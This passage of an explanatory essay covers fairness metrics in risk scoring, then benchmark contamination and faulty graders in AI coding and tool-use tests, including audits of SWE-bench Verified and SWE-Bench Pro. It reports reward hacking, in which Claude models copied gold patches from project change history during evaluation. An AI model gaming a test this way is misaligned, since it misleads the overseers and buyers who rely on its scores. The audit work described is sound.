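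The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* each to be the same in both groups. With Broward's published base rates, *x* would have to equal both 1.06 × (1 − *y*) and 0.65 × (1 − *y*). That is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, and imperfect predictions can satisfy them too.

The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's. But the result depends on how the outcome is measured. If black and white defendants in Broward reoffended at the same rate but police caught them at different rates, a score for actual reoffending could avoid the conflict the theorem describes, but a score for arrest could not.

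Neither result shows which metric is right. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation about how to handle the conflict. Northpointe could use the proofs to show that meeting ProPublica's demand would mean giving up calibration, while ProPublica could equally use them to show how calibration was harming black defendants.

### How much has to give

The theorem rules out meeting all three conditions exactly, but a buyer might accept a score that comes close. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

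*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a bound that is easier to use. The calibration gap and the weighted balance gaps must add up to at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the average distance between a person's score and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If base rates differ by 12 points, as in the published Broward data, and scores miss by 0.4 on average, the minimum is 4.8 points. If the score is perfectly calibrated, the weighted balance gaps alone must total at least 4.8 points, so people with the same outcome would get different average scores depending on their group.

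A tolerance can have drawbacks. For example, a contract might allow a five-point difference between the groups on each of the three flag metrics. If the white figures stayed the same, a false positive rate of 28.4% and a false negative rate of 52.6% for black defendants would comply, because the predictive value would be 63.9%, within five points of the white figure. But both error rates would now be higher for black defendants than for white ones, and by the identity, the same is true of every compliant solution.

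Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much unfairness there is to distribute. Their equation covers scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. In Broward's terms it reads:

error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (black share of people with a new arrest − black share of people without one)

The right-hand side is called the "total unfairness budget". Each term on the left is a weighted sum of differences between the groups, with the most weight on differences where both groups are well represented.

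A rough calculation from the eight Broward counts assigns a predicted risk of 32% to everyone in the low category and 62% to everyone in the higher category. These are the arrest rates in each category for black and white defendants combined. The mean squared error is then 0.226. Black defendants made up 66.3% of those with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without, which, combined with that error, gives a budget of about 0.026. Error imbalance accounts for 56% of the budget and miscalibration for 44%. Merging ten scores into two categories probably produces some of that miscalibration, but the flags the two sides argued over were clearly some way from perfect calibration.

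Under this equation, a change that does not affect accuracy can only move unfairness from one form to another, whereas halving the mean squared error halves the budget. In experiments on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness interventions mostly moved unfairness between forms, and that those which reduced accuracy tended to increase the budget. Because the sums are signed, an imbalance against one group can cancel an imbalance against the other, so a small total does not guarantee that every disparity is small.

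Tests on real data suggest that the conflict is often manageable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 datasets in which slightly loosening the fairness requirements produced many models that were approximately fair by several incompatible metrics. Elzayn and Goldin cite similar results from Bell and colleagues, who found that more accurate models left more room for compromise. This agrees with the bounds, under which the metrics conflict only slightly when either the gap in base rates or the average error is small. The results are less reassuring where predictions are poor and base rates are far apart.

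Other researchers change what has to be equal. Reich and Vijaykumar require calibrated scores but equal error rates only in the decisions based on those scores, and they give the conditions under which both are possible. This can work because a calibrated score need not produce flags with equal predictive values. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) replace calibration with Spanning, a weaker condition that can hold alongside equal error rates in nontrivial cases. A buyer who needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone would have to decide whether Spanning is enough.

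*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same way under every rule. It shows that if people respond to how a rule treats them, some rule can equalise both error rates and predictive values, even when the groups face different costs and send different signals. Chouldechova's identity implies that a rule that still produces false positives can do this only by making the groups' base rates equal. The result helps little in judging records from a period when the rule was already fixed.

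### One threshold for everyone

Some critics of error-rate comparisons judge fairness by the decision rule instead. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) defines single-threshold fairness as applying one cut-off to everyone's true risk, regardless of race or sex. Police would meet this standard if they searched every driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband, and nobody else.

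Error rates can still differ under such a rule. Sam Corbett-Davies and co-authors explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that the threshold and the spread of risk within a group together determine nearly every metric in this debate. A group with many people just above the threshold will have many false positives, because those people are flagged on fairly weak evidence, while a group whose members are nearly all very safe or very risky will have few. An auditor who sees only the error rates can't easily tell discrimination from a difference in the spread of risk.

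Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, since the averages include people far from the threshold as well as those at the margin. It weakens Northpointe's comparison of predictive values as well as ProPublica's comparison of error rates. Suppose that half the drivers searched in one group have a 10% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 90% chance. In another group, the chances are 10% and 30%. Searches succeed 50% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second, even though police applied the same threshold to both. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates could mislead in practice. They developed a test that estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together.

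### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an invented case to test 11 proposed criteria. Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to Room A or Room B. Every coin carries a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. The algorithm reads the label, uses it as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and nothing could predict better. If the coins land in exact proportion to their labels, the results are:

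| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Heads | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Average score of people with heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people with tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

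The algorithm satisfies only one of the 11 criteria, calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten can be a necessary condition of fairness, because the algorithm treats nobody unfairly based on their room. Equal predictive value, the metric Northpointe relied on, is among those ten.

The base rates are equal here, so under the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, a score could meet all three conditions. One such score gives everyone 0.5 and discards the labels, so being able to meet the conditions together doesn't make them desirable.

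Hedden accepts that the case is unrealistic. Rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence the coins, and real groups with equal base rates would probably have similar spreads of risk. But one fair algorithm that breaks a rule is enough to show that fairness does not require the rule. He also accepts that breaking a rule can be evidence of unfairness.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that a coin's label describes only that coin, whereas a recidivism score has to come from other people's records, because nobody can release a defendant a thousand times and count the arrests. They argue that predicting from other people's behaviour may wrong someone who has a claim to be treated as an individual, and that such predictions may need further safeguards, possibly including equal error rates. This objection weakens the inference from coins to COMPAS,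 but it does not establish that equal error rates are the safeguard required.

Hedden also describes a version that partly answers them. In it, any calibrated algorithm predicts a real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and the people it scores are assigned to two rooms at random. Its error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is still not unfair to anyone on the basis of their room. The reply works best for small rooms, because random assignment would give two large rooms nearly the same spread of risk. Race, by contrast, is not assigned at random, and it affects the records used to build a score.

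### Would anyone prefer to be in the other group?

Long argues more directly against equal false positive rates, using the example of a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrong, and 20 in Section 2, four of them wrong, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But the teacher wrongly gives a B to 10% of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in Section 2 (4 of 10).

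A student in Section 2 who wrongly received a B complains that the marking was unfair to his section. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way and a B would have carried the same 20% chance of error. Long argues that if a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody has grounds to complain of unfair treatment as a member of their own group.

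The argument refutes the claim that the teacher applied a harsher rule to Section 2. But if the teacher used one rule, deserving papers can receive Bs more often in Section 2 only if they looked weaker on average, and the argument doesn't explain why they would. In a classroom, the difference may be chance. In Broward, it would mean that black defendants who were not arrested again looked riskier on paper than white defendants who were not arrested again, and an auditor would want to know why. A longer record of past arrests, for example, could reflect past behaviour or heavier policing.

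Long also considers a county that gives cash to people at high risk of arrest. To equalise false positive rates, the county would have to set a higher bar for black applicants and deny them money that equally risky white applicants received. The example is an effective objection to requiring equal rates in every setting. A critic of COMPAS could answer that equal false positive rates matter when a false positive means jail, but not when it means a payment.

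Long states that a calibrated tool with a uniform threshold always gives a higher false positive rate to the group with the higher base rate. This is true in Broward, but not in general. If Hedden's Room A instead held ten coins labelled 0.9 and ten labelled 0.2, and Room B stayed the same, Room A would have the higher base rate (55% against 50%) but the lower false positive rate (one in nine, or 11%, against 40%).

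Calibration has weaknesses too. Given the published Broward figures, a tool that gave every black defendant a score of 51% and every white defendant 39% would be calibrated. A judge who detained everyone above 50% would jail all the black defendants and none of the white ones. Long and Hedden both accept that calibration is not enough for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that it is even necessary, because people do not treat a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias.

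### Error rates as a warning

The simplest argument for comparing error rates is that errors hurt people. Chouldechova shows that when flagged defendants get a longer penalty, the difference between groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in the shares flagged. If a flag added ten months, then among defendants with no later arrest, black defendants would serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants. They would bear that burden even if everyone with the same score faced the same chance of error.

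Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration and equal predictive value mainly concern what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction does more harm than a wrong finding of liability.

Hellman looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In the published Broward figures, it is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. At first sight, the tool seems to be set up as if failing to predict an arrest were the worse mistake for black defendants and wrongly predicting one were the worse mistake for white defendants. A court that openly used a lower standard of proof for black defendants would be discriminating, and Hellman suggests that unequal ratios could indicate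 the same lower standard.

Hellman then concedes that the appearance is misleading, because the ratio also depends on how much evidence there is against the members of each group. In Hedden's example, the ratio is three in Room A and one in Room B, though nobody has weighed the errors differently. Hellman still treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate, because they may point to biased arrest records or to what she calls compounding injustice. If black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, and a tool counts that against them, it compounds the earlier injustice even though its data are accurate.

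Hellman's position is easier to defend than a requirement of equal error rates, and it is closer to her opponents' than it first appears. Hedden accepts that unequal rates can be evidence of unfairness, and Long writes that they can be a symptom of underlying inequality. Hellman and her opponents still disagree about how much an auditor has shown by finding unequal rates. On these arguments, ProPublica had good grounds to demand an explanation of the scores, but the error rates alone did not prove that the tool was biased.

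### Choosing a threshold by stated costs

A proof can rule out some demands without a full review of the evidence. If a county's contract required both equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups, and the base rates differed, no realistic tool could comply. A neutral party could establish this by checking only the base rates. The parties would then have to discuss which errors and trade-offs they were prepared to accept.

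Suppose a county assigns a harm of 4 to detaining someone who would not have been arrested, 3 to releasing someone who is then arrested, and 0 to correct decisions. For a person whose chance of arrest is *r*, the expected harm is 4(1 − *r*) for detention and 3*r* for release. Detention has less expected harm when *r* is above 4/(4 + 3), or about 57%. This is a simple case of a formula that Long gives for any set of values.

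With those costs, the county's decision depends on which data it uses. In ProPublica's published data, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk score were arrested again, so the county would detain both groups. In Barenstein's corrected data, the figures are 55% and 49%, so the county would release both.

Different costs would produce very different thresholds:

| Cost of a needless detention : cost of a missed arrest | Detain above |
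|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | 91% |
| 2 : 1 | 67% |
| 4 : 3 | 57% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 1 : 2.6 | 28% |
| 1 : 15 | 6% |

Serious people have defended ratios near both ends of the table. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which Hellman reads as counting a false positive ten times as heavily as a false negative. Chouldechova cites estimates for risk tools in which a false negative instead counts between 2.6 and more than 15 times as heavily as a false positive.

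The county can weigh ProPublica's complaint in the same way. Cutting the false positive rate for black defendants to 23.5% at the same predictive value would spare 384 people a wrong flag and miss 653 more arrests, or 1.7 missed arrests for each person spared. The change is worth making if a needless detention does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a missed arrest, so it would be justified at a ratio of 2 to 1 but not at 4 to 3.

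Adding up the harms from errors doesn't show who suffers them. A false positive harms the detained person and their family, while a false negative may harm a future victim. Long adds that needless detention may violate a right, which the total may not capture. He also accepts that a higher threshold for black defendants could be justified if detention does more damage to them and their communities. The justification would then be the size of the harm, which researchers can study, and not the difference in base rates.

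## Controlled tests for benchmark contamination

ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on the counts but disagreed about what they meant. With language models, the parties often can't agree even on the counts, because a model may have passed a test by memorizing the answers. A test score is contaminated when it is inflated because the tasks, the answers or close variants were in the training data, or because the system could find them during the test. Whether a model was exposed to a test item is a factual question that researchers can investigate in several ways. But people define contamination differently, and some benchmarks also have faulty graders, which can distort scores just as badly.

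### Four definitions, one agent

The narrowest definition of contamination counts only exact copies of test items in the training data. Broader definitions add paraphrases and translations, and some also include training on similar problems. Another definition covers answers that an agent finds during the test by browsing the web or reading files left on the machine.

Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 programming tasks, and complete records show where it had help. The training data contained exact copies of the task and its fix for 6 of the passes, reworded versions for 10, and similar practice problems for 24. In 9 other passes, the agent looked up the fix during the test. It had no such help with the remaining 21.

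| What counts as contamination | Passes disqualified | Passes left |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 6 | 64 |
| Copies and paraphrases | 16 | 54 |
| Copies, paraphrases and similar problems | 40 | 30 |
| Answers found during the test | 9 | 61 |

A buyer who required 60 clean passes would accept the agent under the top and bottom rows and reject it under the other two. More evidence would not help, because the records are already complete.

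Auditors and developers can reasonably disagree about what counts as contamination. A student who practises on similar problems isn't cheating, but practice distorts a comparison between models if one has had more of it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave older and newer open models the same extra training on the kind of task in the test, and much of the newer models' lead disappeared. With that method, the two sides don't have to agree on whether practice counts as contamination. A developer could defend web searches as part of a programmer's job, but that defence is weak when the agent finds the finished fix for the bug in the task, because a customer's new bug has no published fix.

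Removing a pass from the score also assumes that the agent would have failed without help, which may be false. Most contamination tests can show only that a model was exposed to an item. Measuring how much exposure raised the score requires a different kind of test.

### What each test can prove

The tests differ in what they require of the person running them:

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
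| Text overlap | The training data, which usually only the developer has |
| Canary string | Access to the model |
| Reproducing withheld details | Access to the model |
| Preference for the published order | The probabilities the model assigns to a given text |
| Newly written parallel test | Access to the model, and people to write new items |

To test for text overlap, the developer cuts each test item into overlapping runs of words, searches the training data for each run, and marks any item with a match. It then compares the model's score on the unmarked items with its score on the whole set. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), using runs of 8 to 13 words. Their search marked many reading-comprehension items because the passages were in the training data, although the questions and answers were not. A match therefore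 doesn't prove that the model saw the answers, and a search can also miss contamination. In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded benchmark items. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on those benchmarks, and word-matching searches missed the reworded items. Outsiders have to trust the developer's account of a search unless they can access the training data.

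A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can find those files and remove them before training. Nobody could guess the code, so a model that can recite it must have trained on some text containing it. But that text might be a discussion of the canary, and checking for the code would not detect a copy of the tasks that lacks it. The safeguard also depends on developers filtering properly. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 GPT-4 report that parts of BIG-bench, which has a canary, had entered the training data by mistake.

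In a reproduction test, evaluators ask a model for details that it should not be able to work out. In 2023, Chunyuan Deng and co-authors hid one wrong option from each multiple-choice question in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and asked models to supply it. Even someone who knows the subject can't work out which wrong answers the examiner chose. GPT-4 gave the exact wording 57% of the time and ChatGPT 52%. Both models are now outdated, but the design is still useful. A model that fails to recite an item may still have seen it, since training can discourage recitation, and even a partly remembered answer can help.

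Oren, Meister and colleagues devised a more rigorous test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (2023). A benchmark file lists its items in some order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file as published, then shuffles the items *m* times and measures each version. If *k* of the shuffled versions are at least as probable as the original, the p-value is

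(*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of a test set than to any of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 1%. A neutral party could set that threshold beforehand and know the risk of a false accusation. Few tests available to outsiders make that risk known. Oren and co-authors planted test sets in the training data of a small model and detected some that appeared only a few times. They found little evidence of pervasive contamination in the public models of the time.

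The order test can miss even complete contamination, because a model may have memorised every answer from items that were each on a separate web page, without being trained on the file itself. The test also needs probabilities that many commercial services don't reveal.

A newly written parallel test measures score inflation more directly. GSM8k is a public set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the two sets on number of steps, answer size and how often people solved the problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they reported that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, and that several model families did worse at almost every size. The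 leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8k text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

For a model that scores about 80% on both sets, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about three points 95% of the time, so a two-point gap is inconclusive but an eight-point gap is hard to dismiss. The method requires the two sets to be equally hard, and the leading models' steady scores are some evidence that they were. It also works only while the new items are held out, meaning kept from the developer, which does not always happen. OpenAI, for example, had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it had paid for.

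### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a reported issue with the code change that the project accepted to resolve it, known as the gold patch. A model sees the issue and the old code and writes its own fix. Hidden tests check that the issue is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's site describes the subset as a collaboration with OpenAI.

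On 23 February 2026, OpenAI told other developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its reasons, given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), were that many tests reject correct fixes and that models had trained on the answers.

To check the tests, OpenAI picked 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, the tests for one problem from the project pylint import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing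 from the description. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited the problems where unfair tests were most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, still well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI estimated earlier in *SWE-bench Verified*.

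An audit that starts from a model's failures also tends to find faults that lowered its score. Tests that accept bad fixes would more often turn up among the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, which OpenAI left out of the audit. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests that the benchmark is also too generous in one sense. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, asked maintainers of such projects to judge fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected roughly half. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the code failed to work, because maintainers apply broader standards than a test does and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

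A model that solved every problem except the 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem test. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only" that is not requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. That detail could have come from Django's release notes, without any exposure to the benchmark. This would not be contamination under the exact-copy definition, but OpenAI counts it because the model had information that the task was supposed to withhold.

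Unfair tests and remembered answers make each other worse. Suppose two agents each write a correct fix 60% of the time, and the tests accept 10% of wrong fixes. The tests reject 25% of the first agent's correct fixes but only 5% of the second's, because the second agent remembers the names the tests require. The first agent's expected score is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 49%, and the second's is 61%. If the tests had the same error rates for both agents, their expected scores would be equal.

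OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for exposure to the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, gold patch and tests, and had it question the three models over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. OpenAI reported that, for certain tasks, all three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement.

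The published examples vary in strength as evidence. Gemini received only the task number and gave the changed line of code and its position in the file. GPT-5.2 received part of the issue's title and produced the gold patch, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. However, every later version of Django contains the same check, so the model may have reproduced it from one of those. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code that the gold patch deletes, but those lines were in the project's public source before the fix, and the prompt had described the change. The answer proves that Claude was trained on the file, but is weaker evidence that it was trained on the fix.

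These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points any model gained as a result, because OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model could recite. A parallel test like GSM1k could estimate the gain, using issues fixed in the same 12 projects after a model's training ended.

OpenAI was auditing a benchmark it had helped make, and it published evidence against both its own model and its earlier review. That makes the findings more credible, although any developer whose score has stalled would also welcome a finding that the remaining problems are unfair.

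### Three audits of the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark introduced for Scale AI in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 are held out, and 276 come from 18 private codebases obtained from startups. The public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone distributing modified versions to share the source, which Scale expected to deter AI developers from training on the code. A licence is a much weaker barrier than secrecy, but when OpenAI questioned models, it found fewer and milder signs of exposure, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

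Scale also found that GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% on the public tasks to 14.9% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. Contamination could explain the drops, but the private code may also be harder, since Scale did not match the two sets for difficulty as it had for GSM1k. The held-out tasks come from the same kind of project as the public ones and would make a fairer comparison, but Scale keeps those results off its public leaderboards.

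*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected to the recommendation the next day. It reported that Claude had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks, and that the most common fault was tests that barely checked the required feature. The tests for one task wrongly expected the operator "is not one of" to return false for a value missing from the list, because Scale had copied them from a version of the project that still contained the bug.

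In May 2026, the startup Datacurve published a larger audit along with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each fix worked. VentureBeat reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted wrong fixes 8.5% of the time, rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and gave the wrong verdict in about a third of trials overall.

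Those figures are consistent only if 8.5% and 24% are both shares of all trials. If they were shares of the wrong fixes and of the correct fixes, the overall error rate could not exceed 24%. On that reading, the graders understated the average success rate by about 15 points. No human checked the judge's verdicts, and Datacurve had a rival benchmark to promote, whose own graders showed error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. However, Datacurve published its data and the agents' full records, so others can check the result.

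Datacurve also found reward hacking, which is exploiting the scorer or the setup instead of doing the intended work. The public test environment included each project's full change history, which contained the gold patch. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 copied the answer from that history in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both OpenAI models, never did. The copied answers made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes, which implies that it passed about 67% of its runs, or 55% without the copies. A party would quote 67% if it counts only training data as contamination, or 55% if it also counts lookups.

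The lower figure may be too low, because the model could have solved some of those tasks unaided. In its own test, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, hid the change history and blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. The two tests used different harnesses, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running the same agent in the same harness, with and without the history, would directly measure how much the history inflates the score.

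OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

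The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 passes. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain some of these passes, and the engineers named that as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. At least 36 passes would have come from tasks with another main fault, such as a requirement missing from the instructions. The model may have guessed well or remembered the answers on those tasks.

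All three audits found the graders unreliable, but they differed on the main kind of error. The February audit found mostly lenient tests, while Datacurve found almost three times as many wrongful rejections as wrongful passes. Part of the difference may come from what they counted. Datacurve counted wrong verdicts on fixes that models wrote, whereas the other two audits counted faulty tasks. A lenient test gives a wrong verdict only when the fix is incorrect, so it would add to a count of faulty tasks more often than to a count of wrong verdicts.

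According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page for the code, Scale had removed some outdated or unintended tests on 9 February, before any of these audits. Its main page for the benchmark still had no reply to the criticism on 22 October. Scale was already in a delicate position because it ranks models from companies that buy its services. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that Meta's deal with Scale raised concerns that Meta might learn about its rivals' work. A Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, led Scale's leaderboard in October 2026. Nothing suggests that Scale favoured it, but a competitor would have reason to want another organisation to score the models.

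The choice of benchmark affected the rankings. In mid-June, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied answers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's 113 tasks as newly written and never added to public projects, which limits contamination. Outside checks of that claim have been limited. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) spot-checked the originality of only one task. The current version of the index uses neither benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

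### Faulty graders beyond programming

Similar faults affect tests of tool calling, in which a model operates external software such as a database or a booking system. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited four such benchmarks. Three experts read the complete records of 496 attempts and decided whether each had achieved what the user wanted. The official grader's verdict differed from theirs on 92 attempts, or 18.5%.

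Some graders were fixed programs that compared an agent's actions or final database with an expected version, and could reject a valid solution that took another route. Others were language models, which sometimes gave credit for work the agent had only said it had done. The language-model graders were also inconsistent. On LiveMCPBench, 23 evaluations of the same setup produced scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so two honest evaluators who each ran the benchmark once would typically differ by 5 or 6 points.

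The experts needed 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per attempt. A neutral party could repeat this work in a serious dispute, at least for tasks this short. The 18.5% figure may not carry over to other models, because the audit used only one model on each benchmark. Like Datacurve, Vaghasiya and colleagues offered a replacement benchmark, called Tool-Veritas. Its grader checks the facts with fixed rules and uses a language model only for qualities such as clear communication. They report that the grader agreed with experts 95.5% of the time.

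### Blind tests at NIST

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme for testing models on data that their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). Organisations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, and developers volunteer models. NIST runs the models in a sealed environment and publishes the scores with their margins of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results for one model.

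NIST's *AITE Overview* names one metric for each test:

| Test | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny devices that trap electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

This arrangement removes several grounds for dispute. If the data stay secret, no model can have trained on the items, and an agent on a sealed machine cannot look up the answers. A developer and its critic would also share one set of results, produced by a third party that sells no models and scored on a metric chosen before the run.

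The parties could still disagree about whether the metric is right. A detection cost function assigns weights to missed events and false alarms, so someone has to choose those weights, as the county did when it balanced needless detentions against missed arrests. A fire service and a city paying for false call-outs might choose differently. NIST also warns, in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Since participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. One that submits many versions could use the scores to fit its model to the hidden items, unless NIST limits the number of attempts.

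Secrecy also makes faulty grading harder to find. Outsiders could find the missing function name in pylint and the reversed operator in SWE-Bench Pro because anyone could read the tests. NIST treats the data it receives as controlled information, so a developer that suspected a wrong label in the genome set could not check it. Before the first model runs, a small panel of experts independent of the data's supplier and the developers could inspect a random sample of items under the same secrecy rules.

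## Outside re-runs of developers' tests

A sealed test such as NIST's produces one set of results for everyone. More often, a developer has already published a score, and an auditor reruns the test to check it. A different result can mean that the developer's claim was false, or only that the two tests differed.

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, used Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, to compare every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At the service's default confidence threshold of 80%, it wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members. Amazon replied that it advised police to use 99%, ran its own test at that setting against more than 850,000 faces, and reported no false matches. Both results could be correct, and neither side reported how many true matches the stricter setting would miss. The tests also left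 open which threshold police used, and in 2019 a sheriff's office in Oregon told the news site Gizmodo that it set none. No neutral party ruled on the tests. Amazon suspended police use of the service in June 2020, during nationwide protests over policing, and made the suspension indefinite a year later.

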